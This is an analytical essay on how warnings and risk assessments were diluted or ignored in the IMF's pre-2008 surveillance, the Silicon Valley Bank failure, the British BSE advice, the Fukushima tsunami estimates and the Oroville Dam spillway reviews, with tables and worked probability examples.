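The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which works at arm's length from the executive board, studied the work the IMF did from 2004 to 2007. Its evaluators read published and internal documents and interviewed staff, board members, national officials and people at private firms and other international bodies. They compared these sources and discarded unusual views unless they found more support for them. They asked whether the staff had noticed the weaknesses that led to the crisis and warned governments about them, and concluded that the IMF had given few clear warnings. They did not fault the staff for failing to predict the crisis itself.

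The evaluators partly blamed groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to leave its basic assumptions unquestioned. Most IMF economists believed that financial markets would discipline themselves and that crises were unlikely in rich countries. The evaluators also saw possible "intellectual capture". Staff were sometimes in awe of central banks in the largest economies, which had more data and many highly qualified economists, and hesitated to challenge them. Some feared that arguing strongly against the prevailing view could "ruin one's career". American officials had put no overt pressure on the staff, but officials in some other large economies had pressed them to soften criticism.

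The IMF's system for spotting vulnerable countries shows the effect of this reluctance. From 2001 it covered only emerging economies, although some senior staff and directors suggested including rich countries as early as 2003. Some senior staff told the evaluators that informing those governments would have been uncomfortable. When staff applied a new version of the system to 2006 data in 2009, it flagged the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as high risk. Staff built that version after they knew which countries had been in trouble, which weakens the result as evidence.

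Groupthink doesn't explain everything. The evaluators found that most staff reviewers, the IMF's management and many board members had doubted the 2006 claim that financial innovation was making the system more resilient. But the chairman's published summary recorded only that the directors "concurred" with it. As with Britain's pandemic assessments, readers of the document hadn't heard the doubts that its drafters had. The evaluators recommended that these summaries record significant disagreement.

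Several people warned in public. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, argued in 2002 and 2003 that interest-rate policy should take account of rapid growth in credit and asset prices. In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini, speaking at the IMF, asked which institutions would bear the losses if house prices collapsed.

The most senior person to warn was Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist. In August 2005, at a Federal Reserve conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, he argued that financial innovation could make the world riskier under some conditions. He said a loss of confidence could stop banks lending to one another and cause a severe shortage of cash, much as happened in 2007 and 2008. He urged officials to prepare for a "low probability but highly costly downturn". The IMF put the speech on its website but did not change its work programme.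 When the evaluators asked why, the most common answer was that colleagues had thought the danger unlikely. This was a poor reason to ignore the warning, because Rajan had already said it was unlikely.

In its reply to the evaluation, the IMF (2011) conceded that its warnings had not been early, clear or effective enough. But its staff disputed parts of the explanation, pointing out that the great majority of financial experts outside the IMF had missed the crisis too, and that supervisors had not shared the data needed to tell whether securitisation was spreading risk or concentrating it. They also thought that a rule of emphasising risks more often would produce more false alarms, and that governments would stop listening. The evaluators thought the data gaps mattered less, because the staff had ignored or misread much of the information they had, and had praised securitisation without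 the missing data.

The evaluators agreed with the staff that nobody can reliably predict when a crisis will start. Economists have a poor record of forecasting recessions, and Rajan spoke three years before Lehman Brothers failed, while house prices were still rising. If the IMF had predicted a crash for 2006, it would have been wrong. But the difficulty of predicting the timing is a weaker excuse for not calculating what a 30% fall in house prices would do to banks that all held similar assets, because that calculation did not require a date.

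### Silicon Valley Bank

Stress testing changed greatly after the crisis. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested 19 of the largest American banks together against the same recession scenario, and the following year Congress made such tests a regular requirement. This shows whether the banks would all be weak at once. But the Fed still calculated each bank's losses separately, so in the tests one bank's forced sales did not reduce the value of another's assets.

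The Fed's choice of scenarios was also narrow. In its severe scenario for 2022, interest rates were low, as in a typical recession, with short-term rates near zero and the ten-year rate falling to 0.75%. But in March 2022 the Fed began raising rates to control inflation, and within a year its main rate had gone from near zero to more than 4.5%.

When interest rates rise, existing bonds that pay lower rates lose value. Silicon Valley Bank in California had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds when rates were low. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, while its total capital was about $16 billion. Accounting rules did not require it to deduct that loss unless it sold. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers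 withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

That April, the Federal Reserve published its own review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The reviewers blamed the bank's managers first. When the bank's models showed that it was exceeding its limits on interest-rate risk, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the risk. The reviewers also found that the Fed's supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had not made it fix the problems they did find. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The reviewers also blamed looser rules for banks of its size and a change in the Fed's approach that had made supervisors less assertive.

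Under those rules the bank would not have taken its first Fed stress test until 2024. An earlier test would probably not have exposed the problem, because it would have assumed falling interest rates, which raise the value of bonds. OFHEO's test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, designed two decades earlier, was better in this respect because it required both companies to survive a large rise in interest rates as well as a large fall.

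## How "no evidence" became "no risk": the British reviews of mad cow disease

The 1989 scientific review of mad cow disease for the British government put no number on the danger to people, so critics have no figure to rework, as they do with the reviews of reactors and banks. The review said the danger "appears remote" and warned about what would follow if that judgment was wrong. Within four months a minister was quoting "remote" without the warning, and ministers and officials relied on the word for seven years.

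Mad cow disease, formally called bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), is a fatal illness that leaves a cow's brain full of tiny holes. Government vets identified it in November 1986 and traced it to meat and bone meal, a feed that renderers made partly from the remains of sheep and other cattle. Related diseases include scrapie in sheep and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) in people, which kills one or two people in every million each year. These diseases take years to cause symptoms, and in the 1980s no test could detect BSE in a cow that still looked healthy.

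According to a European Environment Agency study of the episode, an under-secretary at the agriculture ministry told colleagues in early 1988 that there was no evidence people could catch BSE, but that this did not settle the question.

In April 1988 ministers appointed a working party, chaired by Sir Richard Southwood, professor of zoology at Oxford, to advise on the risks to animals and people. The Centre for Scientific Archives (2024) lists the other members as Sir Anthony Epstein, W. B. Martin and Lord Walton. Ministers received the report on 9 February 1989 and published it on 27 February.

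### The analogy with scrapie

Southwood and his colleagues thought cattle had caught BSE by eating the remains of sheep with scrapie (*Report of the Working Party on Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy*, 1989). Scrapie had been present in Britain for more than 200 years, and nobody had found evidence of a person catching it. The working party therefore expected cattle to be a "dead-end host", an animal that catches a disease but does not pass it on.

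Two centuries is far longer than any incubation period, so the record was good evidence that scrapie is harmless to people. It was evidence about BSE only if the infection had kept the same properties after passing into cattle. There was reason to doubt this, because if the working party's own theory was right, the infection had just begun to cause an epidemic in a new species. The scientists had a reasonable answer, which was that the epidemic did not require any change in the infection if renderers had started treating animal remains in a way that gave cattle a much larger dose.

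On 5 July 1989, Southwood wrote to David Tyrrell, the virologist who chaired the government's new committee on BSE research, that his group had been "forced to argue from analogy with scrapie". He was waiting "with some anxiety" for experiments to confirm the analogy (letter quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, 1999). The official inquiry into BSE later concluded that the early cases had not come from scrapie.

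### What the lack of human cases could show

By February 1989 vets had known about BSE for 27 months, and nobody had identified a human case. Whether that was reassuring depends on how likely a case would have been by then if BSE could infect people. Suppose p is the chance, before looking at the human record, that BSE can infect people, and q is the chance that doctors would by now have recognised a case if it can. After a period with no cases, the chance that BSE can infect people is

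p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

With an invented starting chance of 10%, the results are:

| Chance that a case would have shown up by now (q) | Chance that BSE infects people, given no cases |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 2% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

Even if infected beef could cause disease in people, there was almost no chance that human cases would have appeared by 1989. Kuru, a related human disease that spread in Papua New Guinea when families ate their dead, incubated for more than twenty years in some patients. Most people who had eaten infected beef had done so only within the past few years. The lack of human cases was therefore almost useless as evidence either way.

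Doctors were also badly placed to notice a few cases. The national CJD surveillance unit in Edinburgh began work only in 1990, partly because of the working party's report. The unit's figures (NCJDRSU, *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK*, 2025) show 63 deaths from all forms of CJD in 1994, before anyone is known to have died of the form that comes from BSE. That form killed three people in 1995 and ten in 1996, but total CJD deaths were 47 and 60 in those years, both below the 1994 figure. Doctors recognised the new disease because the patients were unusually young and their brain tissue looked different.

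The working party warned that ten years or more might pass before anyone could give complete reassurance, because these diseases develop slowly in people. It also wrote that if its assessment proved wrong, the implications "would be extremely serious".

Some officials conflated "no evidence" with "no risk". The Infected Blood Inquiry's *Minutes on the subject of BSE* (1989), from a meeting of officials on 22 February 1989, attribute the lack of human cases to the lengthy incubation period. The same sentence reports the working party's opinion that BSE was unlikely to have any implications for human health. If the incubation period explained the lack of cases, that lack did not support the working party's opinion, and the opinion rested only on evidence from sheep.

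Given what scientists knew in 1989, the working party's conclusion was defensible. Its members had a long record for the closest comparable disease, and they acknowledged that human cases could take years to appear and that the consequences would be serious if they were wrong. But their advice on food was hard to reconcile with calling the risk "remote". They advised manufacturers to keep cattle offal out of baby food, but thought the risk did not justify even labelling the cattle brain in products adults might eat.

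### From "appears remote" to "safe"

Parliament's official record makes it possible to follow the wording from one statement to the next. On the day of publication the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, gave MPs a summary, which is in Hansard (1989). The table sets it beside what ministers and officials told the public before and after:

| Date | Statement | Risk to people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 1989 | Southwood report | "appears remote" |
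| 16 February 1989 | Ministerial answer, Hansard | "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted" |
| 27 February 1989 | MacGregor, on the working party's findings | "appears remote" |
| 27 February 1989 | MacGregor, on the government's response | "very remote" |
| 26 May 1989 | Ministerial answer, Hansard | "no evidence of a risk" |
| 13 June 1989 | MacGregor, announcing a ban on some offal | "remote" |
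| May 1990 | Chief medical officer | everyone can eat British beef safely |

The point about delay disappeared first. MacGregor did not mention incubation periods or a ten-year wait in his summary. He told MPs that there was no evidence of any link between CJD and BSE. That was true, but it would also have been true if thousands of people were already infected.

MacGregor still included the warning about consequences in February, although "extremely serious" had become "serious". A few paragraphs later, when he turned from the working party's findings to the government's plans, "appears remote" became "very remote". Hansard records the same change in the version that Baroness Trumpington gave the House of Lords. "Appears" had signalled a judgement on limited evidence, while "very" suggested that someone had measured the risk and found it tiny. By 13 June, in the statement recorded in Hansard,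 MacGregor said only that the working party "regarded the risk to humans as remote", and he left out the warning about consequences.

Each statement was close to something the scientists had written, so the meaning could change without anyone lying. "No evidence of a risk" can mean that researchers looked for a risk, under conditions that would have revealed one, and found none, or that nobody has been able to look yet. In 1989 only the second meaning was accurate, but a listener would naturally assume the first.

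In May 1990 news broke that a pet cat had died of a disease similar to BSE. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the death suggested that BSE might infect species that scrapie did not, which weakened the analogy between the two diseases. The government responded with more reassurance. Sir Donald Acheson, the chief medical officer, said that everyone, including children and hospital patients, could eat British beef safely. John Gummer, who had succeeded MacGregor, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

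Officials kept reassuring the public until the end of 1995. According to Farmers Weekly's *Safe beef did not mean zero risk*, Acheson's successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, endorsed newspaper advertisements by the beef industry's marketing body that December. Calman later told the inquiry that he had never ruled out BSE passing to people, and that by then he had serious doubts about how well the controls were working. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that doctors had found ten cases of a new form of CJD in young people, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation.

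### Southwood's private view

Southwood had been more worried about medicines than his report suggested. Manufacturers used serum from cattle blood to make some vaccines, and injecting an infection passes it on much more efficiently than eating it. Doctors already knew that injections could transmit CJD, because some patients had died of it after treatment with growth hormone from human corpses. In the letter of July 1989 Southwood told Tyrrell that he would have thought the possibility of human infection "moderately high" if manufacturers made injected medicines from the tissues of infected animals. About four months earlier, MacGregor had told MPs that the government's medicines committees agreed any such risks "appear remote".

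The letter became public at the inquiry in December 1998. Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* (1998) opened by reporting that Southwood had believed there was a "moderately high" risk of BSE passing to people, but didn't mention until the second paragraph that he meant the risk from injections. Southwood was not saying that beef was dangerous to eat. Journalists could drop a qualification as easily as ministers could, and in this case it made the risk sound greater.

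Southwood gave more damaging evidence in July 1999. According to Farmers Weekly's *Health Dept played down BSE threat* (1999), he admitted that the working party had played down the possible threat from vaccines when it wrote that the risks "appeared remote". Its members feared that a stronger warning would lead people to refuse established vaccines and that some would die as a result.

That fear was well founded. In the 1970s many British parents had refused the whooping cough vaccine after a safety scare, and epidemics followed. Measles or whooping cough in unvaccinated children could easily have been a greater danger than a small chance of BSE in a vaccine. This was a reason to be careful about what to tell parents, but vaccine makers needed to know the full concern so that they could find serum from countries without BSE. The government promised them extra guidance on manufacturing, but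 the inquiry heard a claim that the Department of Health had never passed on how worried the scientists were. Farmers Weekly reported that manufacturers kept using bovine serum in a range of medicines until 1991.

There may also have been pressure over money. Southwood told the inquiry that Sir Derek Andrews, then the ministry's most senior official, had said he hoped the recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews replied that no record supported this reading of their conversation, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998). Nobody has shown that any such pressure changed the wording on human health, and the working party did recommend some costly measures.

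### Good precautions, weakly enforced

The government did not use the word "remote" as an excuse to do nothing. It acted on several fronts before most of the public had heard of the disease:

- On 18 July 1988 it banned feeding the remains of cattle and sheep to cattle and sheep.
- On 8 August 1988 it began the compulsory slaughter of cattle with symptoms, and their carcasses no longer went for food.
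- On 30 December 1988 it banned the sale of milk from suspect cattle.
- In June 1989 it announced a ban on using the brain, spinal cord, spleen, thymus and tonsils of any cattle in human food. The ban took effect that November.

The offal ban went further than the working party had advised, and it was probably the most important protection people had. The slaughter policy removed only visibly ill cattle, while infected cattle look healthy for years. MacGregor noted in June 1989 that removing the riskiest organs from every carcass would deal with those animals too. But he presented the measure as a matter of "extreme prudence" that would give "even more reassurance to the public".

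This presentation mattered in slaughterhouses and feed mills, because people who believe a rule exists mainly for show have little reason to follow it strictly. *BSE* (Driver, 2000) reported the inquiry's finding that feed companies had deliberately broken the rules on bovine offal in cattle feed and that thousands more animals became infected as a result. Lord Phillips, the judge who led the inquiry, said the biggest single factor in the spread was a failure to realise how little infected material could pass on the disease.

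The scientists, meanwhile, assumed that the controls worked. *Government misled scientists over BSE controls* (Farmers Weekly, 1998) reports Tyrrell's evidence that his committee had endorsed the safety of beef in 1990 partly because of the offal ban. Its members learned only in 1995 that many people were ignoring the controls. Calman also said that the official assurances had assumed proper enforcement. But the people who had to carry out the ban had heard that the risk was remote, so neither group had reason to check the other's assumption.

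The government's forecast for cattle was wrong as well. In February 1989, after 2,888 confirmed cases, a minister told MPs that incidence would probably stay at its current level until 1993 and then decline. Vets confirmed more than 36,000 cases in 1992 alone. Southwood later argued in *Too secret...too late* that if officials had applied the feed ban rigorously, the disease would have disappeared from British herds before the first human case. His claim is hard to test, but many cattle born after the ban did develop BSE.

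### The Phillips Inquiry

The government that took office in 1997 set up a public inquiry under Phillips, which published its findings on 26 October 2000. It found that the previous government had not lied to the public about BSE. Ministers and officials had believed that the risk to people was remote, and they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmed overreaction. But the inquiry concluded that the "campaign of reassurance" had been a mistake, and that the public felt betrayed when Dorrell made his announcement in 1996. It also found that people had cited the Southwood report as settled science, when it was a provisional opinion.

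Phillips thought the government's measures had been sensible, though some came late and officials had not enforced them well enough. In a debate on the findings (Hansard, 2001), one MP pointed out that Phillips had linked poor enforcement to the political wish for a "culture of deregulation". The MP also noted that ministers had known of civil servants' concerns about human health since 24 February 1988 and had not told the public.

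Southwood partly defended the officials, asking how the public would have judged them if they had destroyed the beef trade in the 1980s and BSE had then turned out to be "just an exotic scrapie". Beef was an important industry, and the agriculture ministry, which both promoted and regulated farming, knew how easily sales could collapse. This explains why officials were reluctant to impose harsher restrictions. It is a weaker defence of the wording, because MacGregor had already repeated the warning about serious implications in February 1989 and the beef market had survived it.

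### How many people died

By the end of 2023, doctors had identified 178 definite or probable cases of variant CJD, the form linked to BSE, in the United Kingdom (NCJDRSU, 2025). All the patients died. Yearly deaths rose from 3 in 1995 to a peak of 28 in 2000, eleven years after MacGregor announced the offal ban, and fell to 2 in 2008. The working party's "decade or more" was a good estimate of how long the uncertainty would last.

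In a population of about 57 million, 178 deaths is roughly 1 person in 320,000, which can fairly be called a remote risk for any one person. But the working party had been judging whether BSE could pass to people at all, and it could. Once it had, nobody knew for several years whether the toll would be in the hundreds or the tens of thousands, because nobody knew how many people were incubating the disease. The final figure was low partly because of the precautions and partly by luck, since BSE turned out to infect people much less easily than cattle.

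### What changed for advisory committees

Phillips wanted advisers to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind their conclusions, and governments to publish the advice. In December 2001 the government issued its first code of practice for scientific advisory committees, which told them to explain how they had dealt with uncertainty and to record differences of opinion. The committee on BSE and related diseases began holding meetings in public. A new Food Standards Agency, which had no duty to promote farming, had already taken over responsibility for food safety in 2000.

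In 2001, during an outbreak of foot and mouth disease in British livestock, Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of the three members of the BSE inquiry, complained that the officials handling the outbreak had overlooked the inquiry's recommendations. He feared that its report would become a "£26m doorstop", according to Just Food.

The code also governed only how committees wrote their advice and did not bind the officials who quoted it. The Southwood report had stated its uncertainties in 1989, but ministers and departments left them out when they summarised it. In 2013 another committee refused to estimate the likelihood of a new epidemic, and the national risk assessment similarly omitted that refusal. Southwood had suggested that the government's chief scientist should perhaps have to audit what departments did with scientific advice after they received it.

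## Asking for more proof before acting: Fukushima and Oroville Dam

Before the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan and the spillway failure at Oroville Dam in California, specific warnings reached people who could act on them. At Fukushima, the company that ran the plant asked for another study, and its regulator allowed it to. At Oroville, state and federal officials relied on an earlier conclusion that the rock was sound, without checking it against the original records.

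### The height of the wave at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) started the six reactors of its Fukushima Daiichi plant between 1971 and 1979. Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, with their emergency power systems in the same buildings. Engineers estimated the highest tsunami three times before a real one arrived:

| Year | Basis | Highest water level |
|---|---|---|
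| 1966 | Tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' standard method | 5.4 to 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Government earthquake committee's assessment | 15.7 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | about 15.5 m |

The first two figures come from a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, and the last two from the facts set out in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court*.

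The estimated tsunami height rose from 5.7 to 15.7 metres because of a disagreement about how to treat places with no recorded disaster. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method that starts with the past tsunami that most affected a site. Engineers model the earthquake that caused it, vary the model within reasonable limits and take the highest water level. Nobody had recorded a great tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, so engineers using this method had no large tsunami to start from there.

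That July the government's Earthquake Research Committee concluded that an earthquake like the one in 1896 could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, a deep furrow in the sea floor that runs past Fukushima. The 1896 earthquake caused a tsunami that killed about 22,000 people farther north. The committee estimated the chance of another such earthquake somewhere along the trench at about 20% in 30 years.

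For a single plant, the risk was lower. A 20% chance over 30 years is about 0.74% a year. Assuming, roughly, that a quarter of the trench could send such a wave to Fukushima, the yearly chance there was about 0.19%, or 1 in 540. That is still 37 times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate for a core melt from all causes.

In 2006 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told designers to allow for tsunamis that were extremely rare but could reasonably occur during a plant's life. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), instructed utilities to reassess their existing plants. Around April 2008 a TEPCO affiliate reported results based on the earthquake committee's assessment, calculating a wave of 15.707 metres at the south-eastern front of the site and up to 2.6 metres of water around Unit 4.

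TEPCO began to consider defences, but in July 2008 Sakae Muto, deputy chief of its nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter first (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). A 2011 presentation by the society shows work on wave sources running from April 2009 to March 2012. In the meantime, TEPCO kept its old design level.

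The request was not unreasonable, since the society had written the accepted method and there was no record of the committee's earthquake happening off Fukushima. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a company spokesman described the 2008 calculation as a trial "without reasonable wave source models". But the dispute was over whether a gap in the record meant safety. By the 3/n rule, even 400 years without such a wave would be consistent with a yearly risk as high as about 1 in 130.

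Geologists had found traces of the Jogan tsunami, which struck north-eastern Japan in 869. In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government research institute, asked a regulatory panel why it had not mentioned this tsunami. "I find it unacceptable," he said. TEPCO sent this question to the engineering society too. It also dug for sand that the wave might have left, and found none in the south of Fukushima prefecture, according to TEPCO (2011). The lack of sand is weak reassurance, because erosion and farming can destroy such layers. On 7 March 2011 the company showed NISA its tsunami estimates at a meeting that lasted about half an hour.

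Official guidance had also discouraged reviewers from asking what a flood would do to the plant's power supply, which keeps the reactors cool. In a 1990 design guide, the Nuclear Safety Commission advised that reviewers need not consider a long total loss of AC power, because workers could be expected to repair the transmission lines or the emergency generators. That is plausible when one line or generator breaks down, but a flood can disable all the generators at once and block the way to them.

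On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami flooded the emergency systems. The cores of Units 1 to 3 melted. A follow-up investigation published by the International House of Japan (2026) reports that 160,000 people were displaced at the peak and that there were 2,301 related deaths by March 2020. The evacuation itself killed some evacuees, many of them old or ill. A Supreme Court judge noted in 2022 that there had been no report of a resident dying from radiation.

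### Was the tsunami foreseeable?

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, which called the accident "manmade" in its July 2012 report. It found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. It also found that TEPCO had moved the deadline for its earthquake reassessment from June 2009 to January 2016 without announcing the change. The commission partly blamed NISA's closeness to the industry. It called TEPCO's own failing a "distortion of risk management", according to the International House of Japan.

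The courts have mostly been kinder to the company's managers and the state:

| Court | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, 2019 | Were three former executives criminally negligent? | Acquitted |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | Must the state compensate residents? | No |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Must former executives compensate TEPCO? | Yes, ¥13 trillion |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Were the executives criminally negligent? | Acquittal upheld |
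| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Must former executives compensate TEPCO? | No |

World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives* covers the first criminal ruling, and Newsday (2025) covers the last. The judges in the July 2022 case thought the earthquake committee's assessment had "considerable scientific reliability" and that nuclear operators had a duty to prevent an accident even if it was only remotely possible. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the High Court disagreed and held that the tsunami was not foreseeable. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge said TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it was not enough to justify swift construction work.

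The Supreme Court of Japan decided the state's case on a different ground, that the state's failure to order a seawall had not caused the accident. The court accepted the 15.7-metre estimate as reasonable and cautious, but the estimated wave would have come over the site only from the south-east. The real one also came from the east and left water up to 5.5 metres deep around the buildings, so a seawall built for the estimate would probably not have kept it out. This is a strong argument about the wall, and it also means that the close match between 15.7 and 15.5 metres is partly a coincidence.

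That argument is weaker as a defence of doing nothing. Even the estimated flood would have put more than two metres of water beside buildings that held the emergency power systems. Justice Kanno, who agreed with the majority, wrote that before the accident experts had not seriously proposed waterproofing the plant in addition to building a wall. Yet the Nuclear Engineering International timeline lists making buildings watertight among TEPCO's steps after 2002, so the idea was familiar. Kanno also found it hard not to feel that TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow" to check the warning.

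Judges in these cases had to decide whether particular people or the state had broken a legal duty, and they were right to ask for solid proof. A safety reviewer has to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, and a warning can justify a precaution long before anyone has proved the warning correct.

### The price of waiting three years

Suppose that protection costs C, that an accident costs L, and that a warning has a chance q of being right. If it is right, the accident has a chance p of happening each year. A company that builds at once pays C. A company that waits for a three-year study pays C only if the study confirms the warning, but runs the risk for three more years. Construction takes equally long in both cases, so waiting is cheaper on average only if

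C > [q / (1 − q)] × [1 − (1 − p)^3] × L

For Fukushima, take 1 in 540 for p and the ¥13 trillion that the district court awarded for L. If the warning is right, three years of delay carry a 0.55% chance of the accident and an expected cost of about ¥72 billion. The decision then depends on how far the company trusts the warning:

| Chance that the warning is right | Waiting is cheaper only if protection costs more than |
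|---|---|
| 20% | ¥18 billion |
| 50% | ¥72 billion |
| 80% | ¥288 billion |

These figures leave out the deaths, and they hold only if the study settles the question and the protection works. If a wall had only an even chance of stopping the wave, the figures would halve.

When a seawall is expensive and the warning is doubtful, waiting for the study can therefore be better than building right away. A wall ordered in July 2008 might not have been ready by March 2011 anyway. Waterproof doors or a few generators on higher ground would have been quicker and far cheaper, and even a 20% chance that the committee was right would have justified starting on them before the study finished.

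A company that asks for more proof and does nothing in the meantime in effect treats q as zero until the study ends, which puts the whole burden of proof on whoever gave the warning. The company's accounts also include the expense of a seawall in the year it is built, but not the ¥72 billion expected loss from a delay, so a manager who postpones the wall appears to save money every year until a tsunami comes.

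### Oroville Dam and the rock that "will not erode"

Oroville Dam in northern California is the tallest in the United States. The state's Department of Water Resources owns it, and FERC, the federal energy regulator, licenses it. Operators normally release floodwater through gates and down a concrete chute, the main spillway. The emergency spillway beside it is a concrete lip 1,700 feet (about 520 metres) wide at the top of a bare hillside. If the lake rises above the lip, water pours down the hill to the river, which the designers expected to happen about once in 800 years.

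In October 2005, while the state was applying for a new licence, three environmental groups asked FERC to order the state to armour the hillside. Friends of the River's *Request for Clarification and Public Process* (2017) reproduces their case. They warned that water over the lip would strip 50 to 70 acres of hillside and might choke the river with debris. In the worst case, they wrote, the lip could fail and "threaten lives in the protected floodplain downstream" (original motion, quoted in Jacobs and Northey, 2017, *Regulators rebuffed 2005 warning about Calif. dam's spillway*).

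The state answered that a licensing case was the wrong place to discuss dam safety, and that inspectors had repeatedly found the dam safe. It added that its geologists had recently reviewed the site and found solid bedrock under one to four feet of soil. Water agencies that paid much of the dam's costs also objected, arguing that FERC had no authority over flood control there.

FERC's licensing staff passed the question to the commission's dam safety engineers. In a memo of 27 July 2006, John Onderdonk, a senior civil engineer, replied that using the spillway "would not affect reservoir control or endanger the dam". He thought the spillway could carry 350,000 cubic feet of water per second, and FERC's guidelines allowed an emergency spillway to suffer significant damage in a rare flood. FERC adopted his conclusion in its environmental impact statement of May 2007.

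The guideline is sensible because lining a hillside that may carry water once in centuries is expensive, and damage to the slope is acceptable if the dam survives an extreme flood. But this holds only if the damage stops before it reaches the lip, which depends on the rock.

On 7 February 2017 water forced its way under the main chute and tore out part of the slab. Operators restricted the flow to limit the damage, but the lake kept rising, and on 11 February it went over the lip of the emergency spillway for the first time. The water was at most 1.6 feet (half a metre) deep, and the flow peaked at about 12,500 cubic feet per second, less than 4% of the figure in Onderdonk's memo. The water eroded the hillside back towards the lip so fast that on 12 February officials ordered about 188,000 people downstream to leave. Operators then sent more water down the broken main chute, and the lake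 fell below the lip before the erosion reached it.

The lip held, so nobody can be certain it would have failed, but nobody had expected such a small flow to do so much damage. The once-in-800-years figure was also the wrong one to rely on because it described very large floods, and the emergency spillway came into use in 2017 because the main one had broken. Poor rock beneath parts of both spillways had made the backup necessary, and it also made the backup dangerous to use. The regulator commissioned an outside review of its own work, *FERC After Action Panel Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes* (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, 2018), which concluded that reviewers had "repeatedly dismissed outright" the danger of erosion because they assumed the spillway would hardly ever operate.

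### How later reviewers inherited the verdict

The state hired a group of outside engineers to find out why the spillways had failed. The Independent Forensic Team (2018) discovered that the first geologists had described the hillside correctly, and traced how later documents came to describe it wrongly:

| Year | Document | Description of the rock |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Geology report before construction | Weathered to great depth in places, and in need of protection where erosion would be critical |
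| After construction | Final geology report | Opens with hard, massive fresh rock, and omits the detailed borehole logs |
| 2005 | State memo | "bedrock that will not erode" |
| 2009 | State study of erosion | Solid below 3 to 4 feet of soil, citing the 2005 memo |
| 2014 | Analysis of ways the dam might fail | Very competent, so failure by erosion is "not considered credible" |

The 2005 memo and the 2009 study both contained evidence against their conclusion. The borehole logs attached to the memo came from under the lip rather than the hillside, and even those showed deep weathering in places. FERC received the memo but, as far as the forensic team could tell, did not notice the mismatch. A table in the 2009 study lists weathered and decomposed rock down to 36.5 feet, about ten times the depth its calculations assumed.

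Repeated reviews make a verdict more reliable only to the extent that they are independent. If five reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw, and each examines the evidence afresh, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If four of them copy the first, the chance is still 20%. The same reasoning applies to reactor safeguards that can fail from a shared cause.

The forensic team found several reasons why the checks were not independent. Consultants reviewed Oroville Dam every five years, but they cut and pasted text from one report to the next and concentrated on what had changed since the previous review, so a flaw that dated from construction never counted. In 1969 engineers had called the heavy flow from the drains under the main chute "mystifying", but later inspectors recorded the same flow as normal. In 2014 reviewers came close to describing the failure of the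 main chute, then ruled it out because it would not empty the lake.

The department trusted its dam partly because consultants and two regulators kept approving it, but those reviewers had relied on the department's account of the rock. The team declined to blame any one person or group and thought the department's trust was partly justified, because the department had paid reputable outsiders to find this kind of problem. Hendron and colleagues were harsher, calling the 2005 reviews "inadequate and misleading" and saying the department had mistaken compliance with its regulators for safety.

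Checking the earlier conclusion about the rock would not have taken long. During the emergency, the department's engineers and geologists went back to the old records, recognised how poor the rock was and argued strongly against letting the lake flow over the emergency spillway. Managers who feared flooding the dam's power station overruled them.

### New rules in Japan and the United States

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Its July 2013 standards require operators to plan for a tsunami larger than any on record at their site, have backup power for long outages, and waterproof essential equipment in case the sea gets past the wall. The rules apply to old and new reactors, and an operator cannot restart a plant until the authority agrees that it complies. This moves the burden of proof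 from whoever gives a warning to the company that wants to run the reactor. It also makes delay visibly costly to the company, because an idle reactor earns nothing.

In the United States, FERC told dam owners in 2017 to reassess their spillways and sent them the forensic team's findings the following January, according to FERC's *Incident Description* page. In December 2021 it rewrote its inspection rules. Every ten years, consultants must now review the original design and construction records and analyse the risks, with a lighter inspection midway between these assessments. That should make it harder to accept an earlier conclusion without checking it, provided the consultants read the old records.

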